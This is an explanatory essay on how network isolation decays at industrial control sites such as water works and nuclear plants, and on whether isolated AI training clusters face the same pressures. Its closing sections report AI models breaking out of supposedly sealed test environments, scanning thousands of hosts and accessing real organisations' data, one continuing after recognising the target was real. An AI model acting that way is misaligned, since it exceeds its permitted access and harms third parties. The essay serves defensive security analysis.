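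Critics can go further and say that drift explains any outcome. If a plant with 12 unofficial links is attacked, it had drifted too far, and if not, it has been lucky or hasn't reached the boundary yet. Dekker's warning that past success doesn't guarantee future safety is true, but it means that no amount of success could count against his theory. The pandemic figures are a similar problem for Rasmussen's theory, because cost pressure could have explained remote access staying high, and safety pressure can explain its fall.

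The theories can be tested before any accident because they make claims about how people decide. Dekker's theory implies that people justify each change by comparing it with the previous rule rather than the original one. An investigator could read ten years of firewall approvals and count how often the approver mentions the original design. Rasmussen expected defences to degenerate when pressure to cut costs dominates, so plants whose budgets shrink should gain more unofficial network links than similar plants whose budgets don't. If they didn't, that would count against his theory, at least for networks.

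Such tests need good measurements, which are hard to get. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes two problems with measuring software systems. The first is that many useful signals are shares of a total, so a change in one changes the others. If the water works' own staff log in less often, the supplier's share of remote sessions might rise from 10% to 20% even though the supplier is doing nothing new, and a monitoring program could mistake this for growing risk. The second is that software changes so often that a model of normal behaviour may be out of date before a rare failure occurs. This problem should be milder in a control network, which changes less often. Krasnovsky proposes a way to handle both problems but has not yet tested it.

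Another objection is that owners made many connections openly, as sound trade-offs. The company that runs six water works from one control room connected them on purpose, and it would be unfair to call that decision drift. Even Snook asks in a heading whether practical drift might really be "sailing", which would suggest that someone is steering.

A series of sound trades can still produce a network that nobody would have approved as a whole. At Zeebrugge, too, most of the people involved were making defensible decisions about their own part of the business. Open approval doesn't rule out decay either, since NASA approved its waivers openly. A fairer test would be to show the owner every connection at once, beside the original design, and ask whether to keep them all. Isolation was traded away if the owner says yes, and it decayed if the list comes as a surprise.

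### Shadow security

The closest direct evidence from security comes from office workers. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in the US and the UK. Most held junior or lower-to-middle management positions, in departments including network maintenance, customer service and finance. In interviews of about 50 minutes, the interviewers asked about the company's security policies without encouraging employees to admit to breaking them. The researchers sorted the answers into themes.

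All 118 understood that they handled important information, and 108 said they actively protected it. Twenty said their colleagues' behaviour encouraged them to be careful. One had a teammate who turned people's screens upside down if they left their computers unlocked.

Many of these people still broke the rules when following them took too much time or was impossible. They often built their own substitutes, which the researchers call shadow security. These are workarounds by employees who care about security but think they can't both follow the official policy and do their jobs. In most of the examples, the employees seemed to recognise that their behaviour was insecure and gave reasons for it. Official security staff and senior managers usually couldn't see the workarounds. Some employees had been willing to report security problems, but the company appeared to ignore them.

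These findings fit Rasmussen's and Snook's accounts better than Dekker's, because the employees knew the rule and broke it to save effort. They also count against the idea that workarounds come mainly from people who don't care. The engineer who installed desktop-sharing software during the pump failure was in a similar position to the employees interviewed.

The sample probably makes the company's staff look more careful about security than they are. The researchers interviewed the first 120 people who answered an invitation in the company newsletter, which the head of information security had encouraged employees to accept. People who volunteer to discuss security may care about it more than most. The researchers also spoke to each person only once, so they couldn't see whether a workaround had grown or spread. Kirlappos (2016) developed the research in a doctoral thesis on large organisations,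 and interviews at a second organisation revealed similar workarounds.

Control engineers could be more or less likely than office workers to break security rules. They have a stronger reason to follow the rules, because a mistake might poison a town's water, and they probably have more training in why the rules exist. But they also have a stronger reason to break them when the pumps stop, and the skill to build a connection that the security staff won't find.

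## What has kept isolation in place where it lasted?

Engineers who care about security still build unofficial links when the official way fails them. Lasting isolation therefore depends on removing their reasons to build links and on finding the ones they build anyway. Each of the main remedies addresses a different cause of decay:

| Cause of decay | Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
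| Offices and suppliers want plant data | One-way gateway | Nothing comes back in, so repairs need a visit | Strong for the hardware, but no measurements of plants over time |
| Emergency links outlive the emergency | Management of change, with expiry dates | Staff time, and links that may close at a bad moment | Inspection results from nuclear plants, mostly for physical changes |
| Nobody knows what is connected | Regular comparison of the network with its drawings | A few days of outside experts' time per visit | One group of nuclear plants' own account, for physical changes |
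| The official route is too slow | One shared remote-access route that works at any hour | Round-the-clock support | Interviews about workarounds, otherwise expert judgement |
| The plant comes to depend on its links | Isolation plan and drills | Extra staff and lost data during each drill | Expert judgement |

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well any of these remedies keeps a control network isolated over many years.

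### How a one-way gateway copies a historian

A one-way gateway usually consists of two boxes joined by an optical fibre. Ginter's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* describes a design with a laser in the box on the control network and a light sensor in the box on the business network. The business side has nothing to transmit with, so no stolen password or software flaw can make data travel back along the fibre.

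The historian normally sends its readings over TCP, which needs replies. Ginter explains that the gateway avoids this problem by copying the server instead of carrying the conversation. At the water works, a typical design would do this in four steps:

1. Software on the control side logs in to the historian and asks for new readings. The two exchange messages in both directions, but only inside the control network.
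2. The software takes the readings out of those messages, numbers them and passes them to the laser.
3. The box on the business side receives the numbered readings and writes them into a second historian, the replica.
4. Billing, planning and maintenance staff query the replica as if it were the original.

The receiver can't send a request for a missing reading. The works collects 43.2 million readings a day, so if the fibre link loses one in a million, the works would lose about 43 a day. If the gateway sends every reading twice and the losses are independent, it would lose both copies of a reading about once in 63 years. But a receiver that is switched off for an hour misses both copies of everything sent in that time, and somebody on the control side has to resend that hour's data.

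A one-way gateway resists decay better than a firewall mainly because nobody can loosen it quickly. The engineer who opened the emergency link needed only a minute to add a firewall rule. The UK NCSC points out that a wrong setting can't turn a one-way gateway into a two-way link. However, the gateway doesn't stop someone from plugging a modem into a PLC behind it.

Ginter recalled that connecting plant data to business software generally saved large facilities 3–8% of their costs. A facility with an air gap loses most of that saving, while one with a gateway can keep the part that depends only on data leaving the plant. Ginter worked for a gateway maker and gave no source for the range, so it is only a rough guide to what isolation costs.

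### What a gateway can't carry

A gateway that only sends data out can't bring in software updates, new PLC programs, remote help from a pump specialist five hours' drive away, or the pumping targets that production planners want to send.

If an owner installs a second gateway pointing inwards, and sends requests in through it and answers out through the first, the pair recreates a two-way link. The UK NCSC advises against this when software on the control side has to process the untrusted requests. Ginter's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* explains that attackers control malware through the same kind of loop, with commands going in and results coming out.

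A single inward gateway can be safer if the owner strictly limits what it carries. The UK NCSC prefers hardware that checks the structure of incoming data before any software on the trusted side reads it. Ginter suggests also simplifying the instructions to make them easier to check. At the water works, planners could send only "low", "normal" or "high", and the control system would choose safe pump speeds. He admits that most owners have to accept the format their software suppliers use.

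Another design puts the gateway beside an ordinary firewall. Remote repairs and updates go through the firewall, which staff switch off in an emergency while the gateway keeps sending readings out. This is less inconvenient than a gateway alone, but between emergencies the firewall can still accumulate rules like any other.

The physical argument for gateways is strong, but it applies only to traffic through the gateway. It doesn't show that plants with gateways gain fewer unofficial links.

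### How nuclear plants control temporary changes

Nuclear operators have long had a version of the emergency-link problem. To keep a plant running, a technician might fit a jumper wire around a faulty switch or disable an interlock, a device that blocks unsafe actions. If everyone forgets about the wire, the plant no longer matches its safety analysis.

The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) advises plants to put temporary modifications through the same approval as permanent ones, and to limit both how long they last and how many exist at once. The emergency link at the water works would look quite different under its rules:

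| What the IAEA advises | The emergency link at the water works |
|---|---|
| In an urgent case, verbal approval from the responsible manager, then a normal review as soon as possible | The engineer phones the operations manager at 2:20 a.m., and a colleague reviews the link on Monday |
| A time limit, with a written justification and a new limit if the change overruns | The firewall rule expires on Friday |
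| A limit on the number of temporary changes | The works allows three temporary links at once |
| A tag on the equipment and at any relevant control position | A label on the workstation and a notice on the operators' screen |
| Marked drawings until the change is gone | A red line on the network drawing |
| A regular report to the plant manager, typically monthly | A list of open links and their ages |
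| A check that staff have restored the original arrangement | Somebody confirms that the workstation can no longer reach the internet |

The expiry date matters most because it can make a link close when nobody acts. Without one, the link stays until somebody takes the risk of closing it. A jumper wire still has to be removed by hand, but many firewalls can switch off a rule on a set date, so that somebody has to act to keep the link. This shortens the life of links, which appeared from the accumulation model to be the most practical way to reduce their number.

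Limiting how many temporary links can be open at once also forces links to close. If the water works opens two a year and never allows more than three at once, they can't stay open for longer than 18 months on average. The IAEA also wants reviewers to consider a new change together with the temporary changes already in place. At the water works, one person would then see the several small weakenings that Rasmussen thought separate departments would miss.

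The main drawback is the staff time required, and the link might expire before the specialist finishes a repair. Extensions can also become routine, as waivers did at NASA. The IAEA tries to prevent this by telling plants to put any temporary change they need permanently through the full procedure for permanent changes, instead of extending it indefinitely.

People may also avoid the procedure by labeling a change as maintenance. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments*, US plants can assess a temporary alteration as part of the maintenance it supports, but they must also evaluate it as a change to the plant if they expect it to last more than 90 days at power. The IAEA exempts replacing a part with an equivalent one, but only if the new part is identical or an earlier safety assessment has shown that it meets the same requirements. Under that rule, the maintenance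 buyer at the water works could not treat a PLC with a built-in cloud connection as a like-for-like replacement just because it fits the same cabinet.

### What inspectors found

US inspectors check whether plants follow these procedures. At most sites, the NRC's *Plant Modifications* (2023) requires them to examine at least two temporary or permanent modifications a year and allots 16 to 48 hours per site. For a temporary change, they compare the installed equipment with the documents and look for tags and for marks on the control-room drawings. They may also check that staff properly reversed a temporary change that is no longer in place.

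The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) reports that the number of findings had been steady and seemed to be a small fraction of the modifications sampled. This is one of the few results for any of the remedies that come from regular outside checks. It suggests that plants usually handle recorded modifications properly, but inspectors can hardly select an unrecorded one. The procedure also leaves cybersecurity to a separate inspection programme, so the result is only weak evidence about network links.

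Until 2010, inspectors had to look at a minimum of three temporary modifications and one permanent one. Now they have to look at only two, and both can be permanent. A good record may justify the reduction, but Dekker would point out that organisations usually cite a good record when they relax a check.

### Visitors who notice what the staff no longer see

Some US nuclear plants had unauthorised temporary modifications despite these procedures. Evaluators from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had faulted several of the Utilities Service Alliance's plants for them, according to the alliance's *After focus on t-mods, success for USA plants* (2019). Examples included a drain hose and a pipe without its proper insulation. James Thorson, who then led the alliance's engineering group, said many had been there so long that "we didn't even recognize that they were there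 at all".

The alliance sent a member of the engineering group and a subject expert to each plant. They spent two days walking around plants with one reactor and three days at plants with two, took hundreds of photographs and showed them to the managers. Each plant then recorded the problems and decided whether to remove them or bring them under a formal procedure. In the 2013 evaluations that followed, evaluators found no undocumented modification that wasn't already in a plant's system for correcting problems, and they faulted no alliance plant on this point.

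This is fairly good evidence that outside visitors notice things staff have stopped seeing. But the alliance was reporting its own success, and it does not give the number of plants or compare them with plants that had no visitors. The plants also knew that the evaluators would look for these changes again. A better test would be whether the hoses had returned five years later.

The visits took four to six working days per plant, plus time to prepare for them and fix the problems they found. A water company could exchange engineers with a neighbouring company in about as much time. An outsider might ask about a modem that the operators have walked past for years, but she can't see a firewall rule by walking around, so the plant also needs other checks.

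*CI Fortify* (2026), cyber security guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, describes two checks to run while a plant is isolated. Staff can inspect routing tables, which network equipment uses to direct traffic, for routes that join the control network to another one. They can also run regular reachability tests, in which a computer on each side tries to contact the other and raises an alarm if it succeeds. A plant with a one-way gateway could run these tests all year, while one with a firewall would have to limit them to paths the firewall should block.

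Bachmann told Help Net Security that control networks are unusually suited to monitoring because the same devices exchange the same messages at the same intervals for decades. A new exchange between devices therefore stands out, if somebody keeps the record of normal traffic up to date. If the record starts after a bad link has appeared, the monitoring will treat that link as normal, so staff should first compare the record with the drawings and the original approvals.

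Owners also need a rule for what to do when the network and the drawing differ. The NRC requires US nuclear plants to evaluate any unintended departure from the described design that staff don't promptly correct, whether it dates from the original licence or a later mistake. A similar rule would let the water works deal with the radio link between its filters and pumps without first finding out who installed it.

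### An approved route that works at 2 a.m.

The engineer at the water works built his own link because the approved route wasn't available that night. Stricter procedures alone would still have forced him to choose between breaking a rule and letting the tanks run dry.

The works could instead create the specialist's account in advance and keep it switched off. When the pumps fail, the operator on duty switches the account on, and the specialist logs in through the jump server with a code from her phone. The account switches off again after four hours. If she needs three hours a month, the route is open for 36 hours a year, or about 0.4% of the time. An attacker with a stolen password would have few chances to use it, although one who already controls her laptop can wait for her next session.

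The UK NCSC-led *Secure connectivity principles* recommend links that are active only when needed (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They also recommend one well-protected route in the DMZ for all suppliers, instead of a separate entrance for each. The owner then has one set of software to patch and one log to read. But when the shared route fails, every supplier loses access at once, and if it fails often, they will find other ways in.

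For that situation, a plant may keep a "break-glass" account that bypasses the usual controls. The UK NCSC says any attempt to use one should trigger the highest level of alarm. With such an account, the engineer at the water works could still have got help within minutes, and on Monday nobody could have overlooked what he had done.

A small utility may not have anyone who can design such a route. Eurasia Review reports that in June 2026 NIST published three model designs for remote access to water systems, based on commercially available products and aimed at utilities with different capacities. The models should reduce the cost of design, but the utility still has to pay somebody to keep the route working at night.

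The principles also call for a business case before anyone builds a link. It should name a senior owner, identify the outside services that the plant would come to rely on, and set a limit on acceptable risk. Later reviewers can then judge the link against the original limit, which could counter the process Dekker described, in which each relaxation becomes the starting point for the next. If the pump contract's business case had limited the link to read-only access, the supplier's fourth-year request to adjust pump speeds would have required a new decision.

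The agencies describe the principles as "goals rather than minimum requirements" and present no results from plants that adopted them. The case for a convenient route has somewhat better support than the rest, from interviews by Kirlappos and colleagues, but nobody in that research tested whether improving the official route reduced workarounds.

### Running a plant with its outside links cut

An isolation plan sets out how staff would disconnect the plant in a crisis and keep it running. Several governments made such planning a priority in 2026. On July 28, CISA (2026) and partners including the Australian Signals Directorate and the FBI announced the *CI Fortify* guidance on isolation.

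The guidance includes a plan in five steps for a fictional electricity company. Each step cuts off more people than the last, and managers decide in advance what would trigger it. Applied to the water works, it might look like this:

| Step | What staff cut | How the work continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote access by people off site | The pump specialist drives in |
| 2 | Remote access from the company's own offices | Engineers walk to the control room |
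| 3 | All links between the control network and other company networks | Billing and planning use the last copy of the data |
| 4 | Less important links to other companies' control systems | Operators phone the neighbouring town for its tank level |
| 5 | Everything else | The works runs by itself, and staff visit the pumping stations |

The plan can fail because of services that nobody thinks of as connections. The Australian Signals Directorate lists shared log-in systems, clocks, backups and data storage among the common ones. If the control-room computers check passwords with a server in the head office, operators may be unable to log in after step 3. The works would need to buy and maintain its own log-in server.

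The agency recommends testing all vital systems together. Suppose the pump computers can check passwords either with the office or with a server in the filter building, which copies its passwords from the office every day. If staff disconnect only the pump computers from the office, these switch to the filter building's server and the test succeeds. But if staff disconnect both the pump computers and that server from the office for several days, the copied passwords expire and everyone is locked out.

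A drill may therefore slow decay as well as prepare for an attack. When the new engineer at the water works found two unexplained firewall rules, she couldn't safely disable them and wait for complaints. A planned three-day drill would let her do that with operators standing by and the neighbouring town warned. She would learn from each complaint which link was in use and who used it. She could still miss a link needed only for an annual report.

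The agencies set demanding targets for how long plants should be able to run in isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance to help fortify Australia’s critical infrastructure* gives three months, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA's aim as "for weeks to months". iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports the three-month target as part of the July 2026 guidance, but the guidance itself specifies only "an extended period". Most plants probably can't meet these targets yet, since few practitioners in the SANS survey were confident they could run by hand for more than two days. However, running in isolation is easier than running by hand if the control room still works.

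Isolation also carries risks, including missed software patches and reduced ability to monitor the plant from outside. Supplier contracts may need to change so that suppliers send people when remote support stops. Bachmann adds that if isolating a plant halts production, an attacker can halt it just by triggering the isolation plan, which he calls a "free denial-of-service button". This is a good argument for drills that measure how much output the plant loses during isolation.

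Some plants can't disconnect completely because their sites are many miles apart and communicate over a phone company's network. The Australian Signals Directorate tells them to treat that network as hostile and encrypt the traffic with dedicated devices. It accepts virtual networks, in which settings on shared equipment keep two kinds of traffic apart, only as an interim measure. This stopgap needs an expiry date as much as an emergency link does, because it will appear to work from the first day and people may never replace it.

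Ginter reports that US directives for railways and pipelines, and a Danish order from 2025, require owners to be able to isolate control systems in an emergency. The agencies give no figures on how often isolation drills succeed or whether plants that hold them have fewer unofficial links.

### Does strict isolation only move the traffic?

Byres expected people to replace a severed link with USB drives, laptops and modems. The Australian Signals Directorate also expects isolated plants to rely on removable media. It warns that the machines that scan those media for malware may not receive updates.

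The substitute people choose determines whether the plant is worse off. An attacker who gets malware onto a USB drive usually has to write it in advance, can't see what it does and may never get a second attempt. Stuxnet succeeded this way, but it is much harder than typing commands into a live connection. A hidden modem gives the attacker that live connection and is worse than the monitored firewall it replaced.

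People are likely to use a substitute for a direct network connection if it meets their need. If a gateway already supplies the office with data, planners have little reason to build another route. Engineers can bring in occasional software updates on a scanned drive. But a distant specialist can't repair a pump at night without a live connection, so if a plant bans remote access and nobody on site understands its pumps, someone will probably install a modem despite the ban. Strict isolation should therefore last longest where people on site can do the repairs.

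The SANS figures on removable media and Bachmann's anecdote about a forgotten dongle can't settle the question. An owner could test the objection by searching for modems and counting USB transfers before installing a gateway and again a year later.

### Where isolation seems to have lasted

Ginter's examples of surviving air gaps included classified government sites, water works and safety systems, while Strand's were all classified. Ginter also said in 2011 that new nuclear security rules required either an air gap or one-way equipment around the most sensitive control networks. Neither man followed a named site over time.

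The water sector is a doubtful example of lasting isolation after the attacks of July 2026, although they reached only a small share of US water systems and others may still be isolated. The incidents at Hatch and Davis-Besse show that nuclear plants had unsafe links too, but both happened before the rules Ginter described.

The remaining examples share some features. At classified and nuclear sites, an outside authority sets the rule and can punish the owner for breaking it, so a manager can't give up isolation for a small saving. Nuclear plants also have operators and engineers on site at all hours, which reduces the need for remote repair. Safety systems are small, and few office staff need minute-by-minute data from them. These features fit the causes of decay, but with so few examples and no measurements, nobody can tell which matters most.

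Isolation may also have lasted at more sites than the public record suggests. Internet scans don't detect a plant with no outside connection, consultants seldom write about a site where they found nothing, and classified sites have good reason not to publish their network histories. The NRC's separate cybersecurity inspections could be a better source, if the inspectors have recorded the connections they found at the same plants year after year.

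## Do isolated AI clusters face the same pressures?

Isolation seems to have lasted longest where an outside authority enforced it or where few people wanted data from the network. A commercial AI cluster has neither advantage. The strictest published design for isolating one is a draft that owners need not follow, and owners usually make money by sending the cluster's output to customers.

### What a training cluster is, and why isolate it

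An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to build an AI model. The computers contain accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic that training requires. Each accelerator processes a different batch of text, images or other data. The accelerators then combine their results and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. They repeat this many times. The finished weights can fill several terabytes. Laboratories also use clusters to run finished models, which is called inference.

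The most common reason for isolating a cluster is to stop someone from stealing the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, examined this risk after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights would avoid that expense. He would still need to know the model's architecture, which RAND thought he might infer from the weights. He would also need computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) adds that these sites hold valuable algorithms and training data, so owners should expect attacks by governments and sophisticated insiders.

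Another reason to isolate a cluster is to contain AI agents, systems that can act, for example by running commands or contacting other computers. An agent that behaves in ways its developers did not intend might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the cluster.

### From RAND's levels to a draft standard

RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 against more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and SL5 as protection for a priority target of a nation state. RAND identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of RAND's report by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

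SecurityWeek reports that RAND did not think anyone could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. RAND estimated that the necessary measures, including completely isolated networks, could take five years to put in place. It also assumed that commercial models have to be available online, which limits how far their owners can isolate them.

Several groups have since begun turning the levels into standards. NIST (2026) scheduled a July workshop with talks on a RAND standard for SL3, an SL5 standard and a framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on earlier work on supercomputers to analyse the threats to AI data centres. It is a NIST draft that was open for comment until September 25.

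The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes isolation in the most detail. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they and their companies don't necessarily endorse it.

The design has two nested boundaries. The outer network has no connection to any external network, but it can include several buildings, even in different cities, joined by encrypted links. It contains smaller networks called "Weight Enclaves", which hold the weights and every computer that needs direct access to them. Each enclave must fit in one facility and run only tested, signed software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so answers can get out, but copying the whole model would take impractically long.

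The enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues call air-gapped don't meet the stricter definition used for plants, because data still passes through an approved channel. The rooms have tighter rules than most control rooms. Wireless devices are banned, and two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times and escort everyone else, including suppliers' engineers.

Anthropic describes a looser arrangement for its own clusters in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). The company reports that it has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, and retired old configurations. These are sensible changes, but blocking traffic by default leaves room for exceptions, which can accumulate as they do in a plant's firewall. Anthropic doesn't give the number of exceptions, and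 this is its own account of its security.

### How strong is each pressure?

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) lists connectivity, the flow of materials and the presence of people among the trade-offs between protecting an AI data centre and letting it operate. Most of these trade-offs have a counterpart at the water works. The ratings below are judgments because most of the networks they cover don't exist yet.

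| What crosses the boundary | Counterpart at the water works | Likely pressure on an isolated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages and training data | PLC programs on a USB drive | Very strong, because they arrive constantly |
| A model's answers to paying users | Plant data for the office | Very strong if the laboratory sells the model, weak if it doesn't |
| Equipment readings and supplier support | The pump monitoring service | Moderate |
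| Building and cooling controls | The works' own pumps and valves | About the same |
| Requests from the power grid | Pumping targets from planners | Weak, unless the grid needs an instant response |
| Training across several sites | Links to distant pumping stations | Strong if one site is too small |
| Researchers' remote access | The pump specialist's log-in | Strong |
| Staff turnover | The retiring engineer | Weaker for settings kept in code, similar for cables and contracts |

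#### Software and training data

A PLC may need a new program a few times a year, while researchers on an AI cluster constantly want new software and data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding everything from outside in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing whatever the screening flags. They acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt a model.

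The reviewers would also hold up their colleagues' work. Anthropic had a similar problem in early 2026, though with quality control rather than isolation. Its staff were creating reinforcement-learning environments, tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, faster than its systems could check them. People had to judge each flagged environment, and Anthropic found that they had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. If reviewers at an isolated cluster faced a similar backlog, they might clear data too quickly, which would weaken the boundary even if no one added a connection.

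#### Answers for paying users

Selling access to a model creates the most direct conflict with isolation. For copying out a model's two terabytes of weights to take five years, a laboratory would have to limit the enclave's outbound traffic to about 13 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 3,000 tokens a second, enough for about 60 people to receive 50 tokens a second each. Serving a million simultaneous users at that rate would take 200 megabytes a second, and an attacker who took over that channel could copy the weights in less than three hours.

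Such a limit therefore suits only a model that the laboratory keeps for its own use. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and would get more value from that research than from customers. They suggest saving bandwidth by summarising results inside the enclave or removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out.

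If the laboratory later decided to sell the model, it would have to raise the limit or copy the weights to a less protected site. Raising the limit could become a clear example of isolation decay. If managers doubled it every year for five years, each change might look modest, but the time needed to copy the weights would fall from five years to 57 days. Larger models would partly offset this because they take longer to copy. The draft doesn't yet specify a limit, so a reviewer would have to compare each increase with the laboratory's original limit.

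#### Equipment suppliers

An accelerator maker, like the maker of the water works' pumps, can recognise faults sooner if it collects readings from many customers. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* claims that most AI security tools also rely on cloud connections to check licences, update rules, receive warnings of new threats and report telemetry. F5 sells security products for isolated networks, so it benefits from this claim. But if the claim is even partly true, a laboratory might have to open a connection for a tool it bought to protect the boundary.

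The SL5 draft also leaves the laboratory dependent on its suppliers. Accelerators would accept only firmware (their built-in software) that the manufacturer had signed, so every update would have to come from the manufacturer, though staff could carry it in on a drive. Hardware repairs should be easier than at the water works because a cluster has thousands of similar machines. Staff can replace a faulty one with a spare and investigate later, without giving the supplier a live connection.

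#### Cooling, buildings and the grid

A data centre's chillers, pumps and valves are operational technology (OT), and their makers can offer the same remote monitoring that the pump supplier did. An intruder who reached only the cooling controls couldn't read the model weights but could force the cluster to shut down by letting it overheat.

Engineers might connect the two networks for a good reason. A cooling system could respond sooner if it knew that a large training job was about to start, so an engineer might link it to the job scheduler. If the cooling supplier also had remote access, it would then have a route to the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several secure areas share.

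A grid operator may ask a large cluster to use less electricity when supply is short. This request can be simple enough to deliver by telephone. If the cluster had to respond within seconds, an inward one-way gateway could carry a few fixed commands, as Ginter suggested for pumping targets. Sending information to the grid is more sensitive. The SL5 draft calls for equipment that prevents outsiders from learning about the cluster's work from its power lines, so detailed live readings of its power use could undo some of that protection.

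#### Training across several sites

Accelerators that train one model usually need to combine their results at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, they do this 8,640 times a day. The SL5 draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so a laboratory that trained a model at two sites would have to carry any large amount of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day. They acknowledge that the rule might make training across sites infeasible and ask readers for better ideas.

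A laboratory that couldn't get enough electricity at one site would have a strong reason to ask for an exception to network isolation. It would probably already have encrypted links between its buildings for less sensitive work, so the exception might not require a new cable.

#### Researchers who work elsewhere

The SL5 draft lets researchers work in distant offices that meet the same physical requirements as the data centre, but they couldn't log in from home. The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so an engineer couldn't log in and try several fixes for a failed training run. Somebody would have to test and sign each change first.

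If a $200 million run lasts 100 days, every idle hour costs about $83,000. Like the engineer at the water works, an engineer who could restart the run from home at 2 a.m. would be under pressure to do so. But the delay wouldn't put anyone's drinking water at risk, and a manager could accept the cost and wait until morning.

Strict rules would also require a large change in habits. In the 2025 talk, the speaker said researchers sometimes still stored weights on their own laptops. The speaker gave no figures but expected laboratories to reduce this.

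#### People who leave

Network isolation does little to stop staff from taking valuable knowledge with them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that, unlike weights, techniques for improving AI systems are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can reveal some of these techniques in a brief conversation.

Turnover can also make network connections harder to explain, and people at an AI company may change jobs or teams quickly. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. A new security engineer might have to ask about a rule whose author had moved to another team within months.

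### How clusters differ from plants

Clusters change much faster than plants. If a cluster's staff opened two temporary links a month, they would open as many in 15 months as the imaginary water works did in 15 years.

On the other hand, engineers often keep a cluster's settings in version-controlled code, which records who made each change and when. A reviewer can compare today's settings with the original ones, which is rarely possible at an old plant. Anthropic also has software review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, which could catch an overly broad rule.

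Settings in code can also drift from what their owners intend. In a case that didn't involve a loss of isolation, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally used some models' private reasoning in their training, which it tries to avoid because doing so might teach them to hide their reasoning. It traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. A repository also won't show a modem that a cooling contractor plugs in, or how a partner company has configured its own network.

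Clusters are newer than most plants, and owners typically replace the computers within a few years. Each replacement is a chance to start with a clean set of rules, but if engineers build the next cluster from the same code, they will copy the old exceptions too. Wool thought the same happened when companies upgraded their firewalls. The building, cooling and power equipment will outlast several generations of accelerators, so that part of the site could age much like an ordinary plant.

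A laboratory can also stop work more safely than a water company can. After its incidents in July 2026, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests and halted its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A water company can't turn off its pumps for that long while engineers look for forgotten links. The laboratory's difficulty in stopping is commercial, since a competitor may keep working.

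A forgotten link is more dangerous at an AI cluster than at a plant. An attacker targeting a plant has to find the link from outside, but an AI agent is already inside the cluster's boundary and can try thousands of routes in a short time. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others.

### Test environments that were not cut off

That test was supposed to take place without internet access. Anthropic discovered that it had access after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that several of OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

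Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during six of those runs. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on securing weights, so lack of expertise is a poor explanation for the mistake.

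Anthropic told each model to break into a fictional system and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and said that the model had no internet access. The machines were connected, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about the connection. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. A newer model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

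The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic found all three on July 23 and 24, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. The path may have been open longer, as Anthropic doesn't report when the misconfiguration began. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Reading 1,000 of the 141,006 at random would have given about a 4% chance of finding any of the six runs. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machines would have revealed the connection much faster. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends the same test for isolated plants.

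Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that the environment is sealed before every test, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs. A monitor should end any run that exceeds its permitted limits. The instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say it has no access. Anthropic follows the same practices itself. When it checked its internal test environments, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not warned it of such severe misbehaviour, and that it had added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to those checks.

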